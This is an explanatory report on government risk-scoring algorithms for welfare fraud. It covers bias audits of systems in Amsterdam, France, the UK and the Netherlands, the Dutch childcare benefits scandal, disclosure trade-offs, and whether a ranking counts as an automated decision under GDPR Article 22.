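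Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which slightly overstates it. When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't satisfy all the measures, but a change can still improve several at once. For example, if the city had flagged fewer non-Dutch applicants, both the flag rates and the false-positive rates would have moved closer together.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal treatment of migrants on average could hide unequal treatment of migrant women. If the model wrongly flagged 5 per cent of migrant men and 15 per cent of migrant women, and the two groups were the same size, the average would be 10 per cent, which might match the rate for everyone else. The city could test for that combination but not for every combination of sex, nationality, age and family status, because some groups would contain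 only a handful of people.

Feedback from a council of benefit recipients and advocates led the city to drop age and some other inputs, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether. The council wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. Bias also reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

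The model probably flagged too many people because its developers had trained it on data in which most cases were suspicious, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off could have fixed that.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants may have differed from earlier ones. Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 54 men and 66 women, or 22 per cent more women than men. A gap at least that large would occur in about three out of ten such pilots even if the model treated men and women alike.

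In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Team members had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases.

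Stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, whose selections the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told Pulitzer Center that he found this part of the decision difficult. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Berkers's concern is reasonable, but the pilot would have been hard to defend even if the tool had been unbiased, because it failed at its main purpose. It sent more people to investigators and found problems no more reliably than staff did.

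To find out which method is fairer, the city would need caseworkers and the model to choose separately from the same several thousand applications. Investigators would then examine both sets of choices, plus a random sample of applications that neither had picked, without knowing how each application was selected. The pilot couldn't provide this comparison if the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, as Lighthouse Reports writes. But according to the Pulitzer Center, people reviewed the same applications alongside the model.

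### What raises the French family-benefit score

CNAF, the French family-benefit fund, included some personal characteristics in its models, whereas Amsterdam's developers tried to keep them out of theirs. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Le Monde obtained the code of CNAF's older models and rebuilt the one in use from 2014 to 2020. Their method and results are in Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*.

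The model used 33 variables, such as income per household member and the ages of the children. Each answer had a weight between −0.81 and +0.89, and the software added the weights to get a raw score. It then converted the raw score to a number between 0 and 1:

risk score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−raw score))

A raw score of 0 gives a risk score of 0.5, and adding the largest weight, 0.89, raises the risk score to about 0.71. The same weight has much less effect on a household whose risk score is already near 0 or 1.

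Low disposable income, disability benefits, being young and having children, especially children over 18, all raised the score. A divorce or a reported change in the family raised it sharply, while a high income lowered it. Some cut-offs within variables look arbitrary. For example, a household scored higher if it had last emailed CNAF three or four months ago than if it had done so more recently or five months ago. That difference alone could raise a score from 0.52 to above 0.6, roughly the level at which CNAF's offices flagged people.

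To see who would be flagged, the journalists fixed a few characteristics and varied all the others. A family with a stable income had an average score of 0.33. A person who worked and received disability benefits averaged 0.66, above the approximate cut-off. These averages include combinations that are rare in real life, so actual scores may have been higher or lower. But they are consistent with CNAF's figures for 2015, when single-parent families' share of investigations was more than double their share of recipients.

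CNAF said that the variables were statistically justified and not intended to discriminate, and that the score sorted files by complexity. Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that the fund had never audited any of its models for bias. A score can be unlawful without discriminatory intent, because French law also prohibits indirect discrimination, including on grounds of disability and economic vulnerability.

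The statistical part of the defense is more persuasive, partly because CNAF trained the model on random checks. Of the households the later model flagged from 2019 onward, 35 per cent had to repay money. In random checks from 2016 and 2017, about 15 per cent owed money. The years and models differ, but the score seems to find debts at a little over twice the random rate. Households with complicated circumstances probably make more mistakes. In another 17 per cent of the investigations, CNAF owed the household money, which suggests that the score detects confusion as well as dishonesty.

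These totals can't show whether flags on single mothers are right as often as flags on married couples, or how many blameless people the score flags in each group. CNAF could probably find out from its random checks by counting the households in each group that had no overpayment and seeing how many of them scored above the cut-off. A few thousand random checks a year would give rough results for small groups, but combining several years would improve them.

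CNAF no longer uses the version that the journalists rebuilt. It has published the weights of its current model, so outsiders can now repeat this kind of test without a legal fight over the code. The organizations challenging the score in court also object to the current model.

### The UK model for Universal Credit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit can borrow against their first payment to cover bills while they wait. DWP has scored requests for these advances since 2021 and refers high-scoring ones to staff, who approve or refuse them. It also refers some low-scoring requests and doesn't tell staff the scores, which is a sensible protection against automation bias.

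DWP first analyzed the model's fairness in February 2024 and found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It released the analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom-of-information law, but redacted the details showing which age groups and nationalities were worse off. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, DWP said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

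DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published in July 2025, gives figures for the year to March 2025. The middle column of this table compares how often the model referred each group, and the last column compares how often staff refused the referred requests. DWP treats a refusal as proof that the referral was correct. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Group and comparison | Relative referral rate | Relative precision |
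|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34, compared with 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54, compared with 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples, compared with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness, compared with others | 0.37 | 0.55 |

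The clearest problem is with older claimants. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were correct a little over half as often. For people aged 66 and over, the referral rate was 49 times as high, though they made up 0.1 per cent of the data. DWP accepted that the model was performing worse than it had expected for older groups.

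Staff refused referred requests from non-UK nationals about as often as those from UK nationals, so the model's precision was similar for both groups. This is consistent with the argument that a larger share of requests made under non-UK nationality were fraudulent. But because the model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate, it also wrongly referred more than twice as large a share of them. DWP adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. If some pose as foreign nationals, genuine foreign applicants are more likely to be referred because their requests resemble the fraudulent ones.

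The model referred couples almost as often as single people, but referrals of couples were correct only a quarter as often, which is worse than the result for people aged 55 to 65. DWP called the results for couples "good" because both figures were below 1, which is a generous reading. People who reported an illness were much less likely to be referred, which should reassure some critics.

Relative precision also depends on which requests staff refuse. If they turn down genuine applicants who can't find a document in time, the model will look more accurate for groups that have trouble with paperwork. The UK National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes older claimants and non-UK nationals as "over referred" and more likely to have to find extra evidence. Requests that staff approved after a referral reached the claimant a median of one day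 later than unreferred ones.

DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, which it found about three times as effective as random selection. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. DWP told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff refused, and that other controls had prevented much more fraud.

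Trendall (2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*) reported in April that an assessment later that year would give details of the retraining. By then DWP had published an official transparency record for the model but withheld 17 of its fields, saying the information could help fraudsters. In July the department wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the assessment (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). In August the citizens' rights watchdog, the IMA, closed its inquiry without further action. The IMA relied partly on classified information, and its assurance that nationality is not an input doesn't rule out proxies for nationality. Its conclusion also concerns certain European citizens, while the figure of 2.27 covers all non-UK nationals.

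Big Brother Watch, which published *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, wants DWP to pause every model that shows unexplained disparities. DWP is instead testing another model, which would help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. A pause would protect people whom a model wrongly refers, but DWP would still need some way to choose which requests to review. Nobody has published a comparable test of how its staff make those choices.

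DWP probably already has the data it needs to test the model for discrimination by age and nationality. Staff check a random sample of low-scoring requests, so the department could estimate how common fraud is in each group and how often the model refers genuine applicants. It can't do this for ethnicity or sex, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

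### Investigations in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands

In November 2024 Amnesty found that Denmark's automated welfare system made it harder for disabled people, migrants and people on low incomes to get benefits, Computer Weekly reports. To measure that barrier, researchers would need to know how many eligible people in each group go without benefits. The same month, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that Sweden's welfare system disproportionately selected marginalized groups for fraud investigations. Random checks broken down by group could show whether those groups also made more errors.

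A Dutch case shows how auditors can compare ethnic groups when data on ethnicity is missing. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile used age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, but not ethnic origin. Auditors obtained group totals from the national statistics office and found that the profile had selected students with a non-European migration background more often. In 2024 the Dutch government apologized for indirect discrimination and promised to repay students.

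The statistics office could count the selected students by origin without telling DUO the origin of any individual. DWP could ask for a similar count using census records, if the law allows it.

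## What a selected person can find out and challenge

Nadia, the warehouse worker whom a benefit office ranked 412th, spent two weekends looking for payslips before an investigator closed her case. She never learned that software had put her near the top of a list because her wages varied. If she believes the office should not have investigated her, she will have a hard time finding anything to challenge.

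### Why there is usually nothing to appeal

People can appeal against decisions, such as a demand for repayment or the end of a benefit. Selection comes before any such decision and normally leads only to a letter, a frozen payment or a visit. Nadia does not receive a decision that she ranks 412th, and if the investigator finds no error, the case ends and she has nothing to appeal against.

Suppose instead that the investigator finds an overpayment of €900. Nadia can now appeal, but only about the €900. If she owes the money, it usually makes no difference how the office found out, which is sensible for a single debt. But if the office checks Nadia every year and never checks a neighbor who makes the same mistakes, she has good reason to complain about how it picks people, even if every demand it sends her is correct.

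Nadia would struggle to prove that her score was too high. Even if she learned that it was 0.71, she would need to know how the office had scored similar people and how many of them had errors, and only the office has those figures. Bank customers can find out even less, because US law forbids a bank to tell them about a suspicious activity report. Whether the law gives someone like Nadia a right to an explanation depends partly on whether her ranking counts as a decision.

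### What a wrong selection costs

Even a short investigation takes up the time of the person investigated. In the worked example of a million claims, the agency flagged 7,000 people whose claims had no error. If each of them spent ten hours finding documents and answering questions, they would lose 70,000 hours in total, or about 40 years of full-time work, and none of that time would appear in the agency's accounts.

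In 2013 the Dutch benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefit its staff should review. New applicants whose applications were selected received nothing until the review was finished. People selected after reporting a change kept getting the old amount, which could also cause hardship. For example, a mother who went from working two days a week to five would get childcare benefit for two days while paying a nursery for five.

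The office later counted the results of about 93,000 reviews from 2014 to 2019, in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

| Result of the review | Rent benefit | Childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 26,069 (39%) | 10,181 (39%) |
| Benefit lowered | 19,186 (29%) | 6,155 (24%) |
| Benefit unchanged | 17,380 (26%) | 7,866 (30%) |
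| Benefit raised | 4,115 (6%) | 1,813 (7%) |

In a third of the reviews, the claimant's benefit stayed the same or went up. These claimants had no cut to appeal, though some had waited for their money. Claimants filed about 3,700 objections, roughly one for every 16 reviews that lowered or stopped a benefit. An objection took about four months on average, and a further appeal about nine. The small number of objections could mean that most of the cuts were right, or that people did not understand what they had supposedly done wrong.

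In about 2,900 reviews, the claimant gave up the benefit before the review ended. Some had probably realized they did not qualify. Others may have qualified but been afraid of a debt or tired of the paperwork. The count does not separate the two groups, and an agency could easily report both as savings.

### How the Dutch model ranked parents

Dutch childcare benefit covers up to 96 per cent of costs for parents with low incomes and a third for those with high incomes. The benefits office pays in advance and works out the entitlement later, so a small monthly mistake can become a large debt by the following year. Its director said the model was meant to catch mistakes before that happened.

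*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the model. Developers trained it on correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new examples. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, each worth a number of points. The total became a score between 0 and 1. In principle, staff reviewed every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that. The authority gives a figure of 100 applications a month, but the office's own count works out at about 360 a month for childcare benefit alone.

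One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Someone with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. On the scorecard for May 2018, the two answers were nine points apart. The director said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. The authority confirmed that the office used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the office said it had done so since 2013. The office dropped the indicator when retraining showed that nationality no longer helped to predict errors.

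Two parents with otherwise identical applications could get different scores only because one was not Dutch, so it is hard to accept the Dutch government's argument that a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Foreigners must live in the country lawfully to qualify for the benefit, so the office had a reason to check residence, but none of the indicators measured it.

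Reviewers could not see which indicators had produced a score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents who asked what was missing or incorrect often got no answer. The model's secrecy was only part of the reason, since officials also refused to explain decisions they had made themselves.

### What happened to the families

The repayment rules turned small mistakes into crises for many parents. Suppose a low-income family's nursery cost €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covered €11,520 and the parents owed €480. If they paid only €400, the office could reclaim the entire €11,520. A missing signature on the nursery contract could have the same result. A high-income family that made a similar mistake would have to repay about €4,000, because it had received a smaller benefit.

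Staff could also label a parent a fraudster, however small the error. If that parent owed more than €3,000, the office automatically added a second label for intent or gross negligence, without checking the parent's intent. Parents with the second label could not pay in installments. Amnesty International describes families who lost their homes, jobs and marriages, and reports that 42,000 parents had come forward by mid-2021.

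Researchers have had more trouble measuring how common each kind of harm was. CBS, the Dutch statistics office, examined whether child-protection authorities intervened more often in these families. It found no evidence of a disproportionate effect on single parents, people on low incomes or people born abroad. But it did not know how much each family had to repay, so it could not distinguish a debt of €1,500 from one of €50,000.

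### How much of the harm came from the model

The model selected about 80,000 people for review between 2014 and 2019, and the government later recognized about 5,400 of them as victims of the scandal. By mid-2021, 19,000 parents had received compensation. On these figures, the model had selected fewer than three in ten of the victims, and that share will have fallen as the government recognized more victims. The count excludes 2013, when the model was new, and it doesn't show that selection by the model caused the harm, because the same family could have faced several investigations.

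Staff selected many other parents without the model. After a fraud report about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, for example, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. This human decision was at least as discriminatory as the model.

The benefits office also tested whether reviewers treated people more harshly if the model had selected them. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 from other kinds of checks. Two outside professors reviewed the design and results. The office found no sign of harsher treatment. When childcare applicants did not fully answer a request for documents, reviewers sent a reminder to 32 per cent of those the model had selected and 7 per cent of the others. Both figures are low, given that a family could lose its benefit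 if it left a letter unanswered.

The rent-benefit group turned out to be unsuitable for the comparison because staff had checked those people shortly before, and the office did not examine whether the model had been right to select anyone. But the childcare results make it unlikely that the model itself made reviewers harsh.

The model still influenced which parents faced the harsh rules. Suppose a non-Dutch parent has a 3 per cent chance of selection, a Dutch parent has a 1 per cent chance, and selection costs a family €10,000 on average. The expected loss is €300 for the non-Dutch parent and €100 for the Dutch parent. If milder rules reduced the average cost to €200, the expected losses would fall to €6 and €2, but the non-Dutch parent's would still be three times as large because the ranking would be the same.

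Nearly two-thirds of the reviews led to a lower benefit or none, but this is weak evidence of high precision. In 43 per cent of the cases where reviewers asked for documents, the applicant sent none, and under the rules trivial errors were reasons to stop the whole benefit. The office also had no random sample for comparison.

### What the authorities concluded

The data-protection authority ruled in July 2020 that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, because the office could have used less intrusive information. The office stopped using the model that month. In December a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud.

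Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines totalling €2.75 million on the finance minister for the nationality indicator, the searches by nationality and the storage of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The minister accepted the findings. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports a later, separate fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

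In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry found that some indicators had no statistical basis and that the office had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. So many of the people at the top of the list may only have been likely to fill in a form wrongly.

The national human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, found that the office's selection methods had affected people of foreign origin considerably more often than others, enough to presume indirect discrimination. This was the most useful finding for individual parents because the office now has to prove in individual complaints that it did not discriminate, and parents no longer need population-wide figures to make a case.

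These measures came long after the harm, and the €30,000 promised to parents was compensation for false accusations, not for discriminatory selection. In December 2024 the government had still not decided whether it owed anything to people just because the model had selected them.

### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Agencies often refuse to explain their scores because fraudsters could use the information. This danger is real for some details. For example, if a model adds points when the nursery is more than 20 kilometers from the family's home, a gang that invents applications could name a nearer nursery. If the gang also knew the cut-off score, it could work out how many other warning signs an application could contain without being selected.

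Critics answer that secrecy also hides mistakes, and the Dutch case supports them. In July 2017 the tax administration told the data-protection authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that the statement about second nationalities was incorrect and the one about selection was incomplete. Disclosing the nationality indicator would have helped fraudsters very little, and it might have ended the practice years earlier.

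The two sides are often arguing about different kinds of information.

| What an agency could publish | Use to claimants and critics | Use to a fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| What the score predicts | They can dispute the target | Very little |
| Which kinds of data it uses | They can correct records and object to inputs | Some, if he can falsify the data |
| How often flags are right, compared with random checks | They can judge whether the score works | He learns his rough odds |
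| Wrong flags by group | They can detect unequal treatment | Almost none |
| Exact weights | They can recalculate scores and test for bias | He can adjust a claim to lower its score |
| The cut-off | They can see how close a case was | He can stay just below it |

An agency could publish the first four with little risk, for instance in a public register. The risk of publishing the last two depends on the system. CNAF published the weights of the French family-benefit score, and its random checks should eventually show whether errors have become more common among low-scoring households. A score is also harder to cheat if it uses data from employers and banks instead of the claimant's own answers.

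Old models are safer to publish than current ones, though a successor may use some of the same indicators. The Dutch government released documents on its benefits risk model more than a year after it stopped using the model. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021) came with a 2014 guide to risk selection and a 75-page privacy assessment. Managers had approved the assessment only after they stopped using the model. Leijten, an MP in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, had complained that members kept learning about the scandal from newspapers. Lighthouse Reports needed formal and informal records requests and months of negotiation to get information about Rotterdam's welfare model.

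The dispute now concerns newer software. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes an investigation in which the regulator questioned whether many of the Dutch tax office's current selection algorithms were lawful. The tax office considers that conclusion exaggerated. Outsiders can't tell who is right unless they can see how the office justifies each algorithm.

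### Three years of questions in the UK

In 2021 the campaign group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating how DWP scores benefit claimants. They suspected that the software unfairly targeted disabled people and wanted to challenge it in court, but first they had to find out how it worked. That took three years, according to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*.

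They learned that software gives claimants a risk score and that caseworkers receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores. DWP said it did not use the scores in any other fraud investigation. Foxglove concluded that, as far as it could tell, the algorithm was not causing unfair investigations of disabled people, and the case ended.

The facts Foxglove lists do not fully support that conclusion. Hiding the score helps a caseworker judge each case fairly, but it doesn't affect whose claims are sent for review. Suppose DWP sends caseworkers 90 of every 100 high-scoring claims and five of every 100 low-scoring ones. Caseworkers would receive a mix, but the software would still largely determine who faced a review. Foxglove does not give the real proportions.

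The description resembles DWP's model for Universal Credit advances. If it is the same model, its low referral rate for people who reported an illness is somewhat reassuring. But Foxglove is right that DWP should have published the basic facts before it used the software. Those facts would have been little help to a fraudster, and publishing them would have saved the campaigners three years of work.

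### Four weeks in New Zealand

On 29 June 2026, someone asked New Zealand's welfare ministry about any AI, predictive analytics, data-matching, risk-scoring or automated fraud detection it used. The ministry replied four weeks later that it did not currently use "A.I. models or automated fraud detection systems" to identify potential benefit fraud, so the requested documents did not exist (Ministry of Social Development, *Official Information Act request*, 2026).

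This is a faster and clearer answer than Foxglove got, but the ministry did not separately address data-matching or risk-scoring, both of which the request named. Data-matching compares records held by different agencies, and it can pick out a claimant whose declared wages differ from her tax record without any AI. The ministry may do neither, or it may not count them as automated fraud detection.

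The ministry also said it had no estimate of total benefit fraud, so it can't know what share its current methods find. The requester can complain to the Ombudsman, but a more precise question might work better, such as whether any software ranks claimants or flags some for examination. That wording would cover a simple rule as well as a neural network.

### Who is responsible

When a ranking harms someone, each person involved can say that someone else was responsible. The official who set the objective did not choose the individual, the vendor only supplied a score, the manager only matched the list to the available staff, and the analyst only reviewed the cases she received.

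Under data-protection law in the Netherlands, the finance minister was the data controller, the person legally responsible for how the benefits office used personal data. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, therefore fined him. Holding the minister responsible stops an agency from blaming its software. But a fine on a ministry has little effect on the people who made the mistakes, and it does not show which of their decisions should have been different. To find that out, an investigator would need a record from each of those people.

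| Who | What they decide | What they should record |
|---|---|---|
| Official who sets the objective | Which problem the score looks for | The target, the alternatives and the reasons for the choice |
| Vendor or in-house developer | The inputs, training data and weights | A reason for each input, test results by group and a copy of every version |
| Manager who sets the cut-off | How many people staff examine | The date, the cut-off, the staff hours available and the expected number of wrong flags |
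| Analyst who reviews the flag | Whether this person faces an investigation | What she saw, what she checked and why she kept or dismissed the flag |

The analyst has the least control, especially if nobody tells her why the software picked a case. Blaming her makes sense only if she had the information and time to dismiss the case. A vendor should answer for false claims about its tests, but an agency that buys a score without testing it on its own cases shares the blame. In the Dutch scandal, much of the responsibility also lay with whoever decided that a missing signature could cost a family its whole benefit, and the table doesn't include that person.

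The Dutch records were too poor to trace many of these decisions. The authority could not verify that the model had used nationality before March 2016, because the benefits office had not documented earlier training. An employee had deleted searches by nationality, citing privacy rules. The office has also said it can't reconstruct the model's selections, so it can't tell parents whether the model selected them correctly.

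An office could avoid this by saving the model version, score, rank, cut-off and main reasons with every flag. Once Nadia's case had closed, the office could then tell her that she ranked 412th when the cut-off was 600, mostly because her wages changed from month to month. She could reply that her hours are irregular and ask the office to note this before next month's ranking.

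## When the law treats a ranking as a decision

Nadia's office could tell her that she ranked 412th, but whether it must depends partly on whether the law treats the ranking as a decision. The strictest European rules on automation apply only to decisions, and institutions usually describe a ranking as preparation for a decision that a person makes later. If the ranking is itself a decision, the office may need a statute that allows it and may have to give Nadia an explanation. If it is only preparation, looser general rules on personal data apply. They let her ask for a copy of her data, which would probably include her score, although national law can restrict that right in fraud cases.

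### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It works as a prohibition, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. There is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the courts read it broadly.
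2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. Guidelines from Europe's data-protection regulators say that a person who always follows the software's recommendation does not count as human intervention.
3. The decision has a legal effect on someone, such as the loss of a benefit, or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

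The second condition mentions profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as reliability or behavior. A risk score for an individual almost always fits this definition. Article 22 allows profiling alone and applies only when profiling automatically leads to serious consequences.

The prohibition has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Benefit and tax agencies can realistically use only the last of these. The preamble lists "fraud and tax-evasion monitoring" as a possible purpose of such a law, so the drafters seem to have expected some fraud detection to need one. The safeguards should at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.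 Police forces come under a separate directive with a similar prohibition.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In a case about a loan, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the argument that a score is only preparation for a decision. A lender had turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

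In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is already a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

They also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA knows but would not have to tell her. The Dutch government accepted in a letter to the Dutch parliament that Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision.

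The ruling rests on a finding of fact about what banks do, as the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, so it doesn't make every score a decision. If the bank had regularly lent to people who scored badly, OQ might have lost even with the same score.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's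 interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

If this applied to Nadia, the office could tell her that she would have ranked below 600 if her wages had varied by less than a fifth from month to month. She could understand and check that without seeing the formula. But this part of the right of access applies only to people subject to an automated decision, so she would first have to show that her ranking counted as one.

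### Does the ruling cover investigations?

The case for applying SCHUFA to investigations starts with the list's effect on the reviewer. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, a Dutch legal article, interprets the ruling as a test of how a score affects what its recipient does. In Nadia's office the effect is large, because the reviewer can't pick a household below the cut-off, whereas a bank can still lend to someone with a poor score.

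A Dutch court had already treated a fraud score as a decision eight months before SCHUFA. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the "fraud probability score" that the taxi platform Ola gave its drivers. Ola argued that it used the score only internally. *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), by Pels Rijcken, the law firm that advises the Dutch state, quotes the court's answer. The score affected drivers significantly because Ola used it to decide whether to take further measures against them. A bad score also implied a serious accusation, which could lead to a driver losing his license. The drivers who sued won this point even though they were in the "not suspicious" group.

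On the other hand, a request for payslips is much less serious than the refusal of a loan, and Nadia kept her benefit while she looked for hers. Reviewers in her office discard about half of the flags, whereas German banks followed a bad score almost every time. The gap that worried the judges in SCHUFA is also smaller here, because a single agency holds the score and the case file and can explain both.

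That last argument is weaker than it looks, because an agency that finds no error never makes a decision it would have to explain.

The ruling seems to fit best where a flag itself has consequences. The Dutch freeze on new applicants' payments, for example, was probably as serious for a family with nursery bills as being refused a loan. The ruling fits much less well where a flag leads only to a polite letter. In cases between these two, a court would need to know how often reviewers depart from the list. An agency whose reviewers forward 95 per cent of flags looks more like the German banks than one whose reviewers forward half, provided that the reviewers read the files.

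Few courts have faced the question directly. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court came close in December 2023, in a case about software that rated jobseekers' chances of finding work. Citing SCHUFA, it told a lower court to establish whether the rating largely determined what the employment service's advisers did. The service used the software to allocate help, however, not to select people for investigation.

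### Two Dutch answers

The fullest official debate took place in the Netherlands, where the finance ministry asked for advice on how its tax and benefits offices select cases. Their software applies many rules to every tax return and benefit application. One rule checks for high deductions relative to income. Another combines past corrections, payment behavior, fines, the use of a post-office box and the number of people registered at an address. If the rules pick out more tax returns than staff can check, a second automated selection shortens the list.

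Pels Rijcken thought this selection probably fell under Article 22. The software settles unselected returns without human involvement, and a tax assessment has legal effect. The firm also argued that courts would consider where the whole process could lead, not just the first step. Dutch law has a general exemption for automated government decisions, but it excludes decisions based on profiling. On this view, the offices would need a specific statute to keep using their software.

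Seven months later, the data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, disagreed in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It accepted that selection is a decision and that it rests on profiling. If the software labels 1 per cent of applications as risky, it has profiled the other 99 per cent too. But the authority did not think that selection usually affects people enough for Article 22 to apply. People the software passes over get the assessment that matches their own return. People it selects have to spend time answering questions, which every taxpayer can expect, and are more likely to have a mistake discovered. The authority did not count either as a significant effect.

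It did list effects that could be significant, including an unannounced home visit that only the software had triggered and the sharing of a person's risk label with other agencies. The authority would probably also see a series of minor checks as significant, for example if Nadia's flag this year added points to her score next year, so that the office checked her five years in a row.

An agency can therefore rank people without a special statute, in the authority's view, if it meets these conditions:

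- It investigates and deals with the risk of discrimination before using the ranking.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- Consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention.
- Selection has no other significant automatic effects.
- The person can find out about the selection.

The third condition is demanding because the official has to understand how the selection rule works and influences the outcome. If the software effectively decides on a home visit and the official doesn't know how the software works, the authority treats the visit as fully automated and therefore unlawful unless a statute allows it. An agency could still hide individual scores from reviewers to prevent automation bias, as long as it taught them how the system selects cases.

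The fifth condition helps Nadia less than it seems to, because the agency can wait until it announces its final decision to give the reason for selection, and she never received a final decision.

This is a more workable reading than Pels Rijcken's, since it doesn't require a new law before a tax office can decide which returns to read. But it depends on facts that agencies have rarely established. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, sent a questionnaire to 86 Dutch public bodies, received 36 complete answers and interviewed staff at 11 bodies. They found no sign that anyone was breaking Article 22, but they did not test any software, and some bodies were still working out which selection tools they had. In general, the bodies had not explicitly considered discrimination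 when they developed and managed these tools. Many also said that selection had no effect on how staff handled a case, but the research on reviewers gives good reason to test that assumption.

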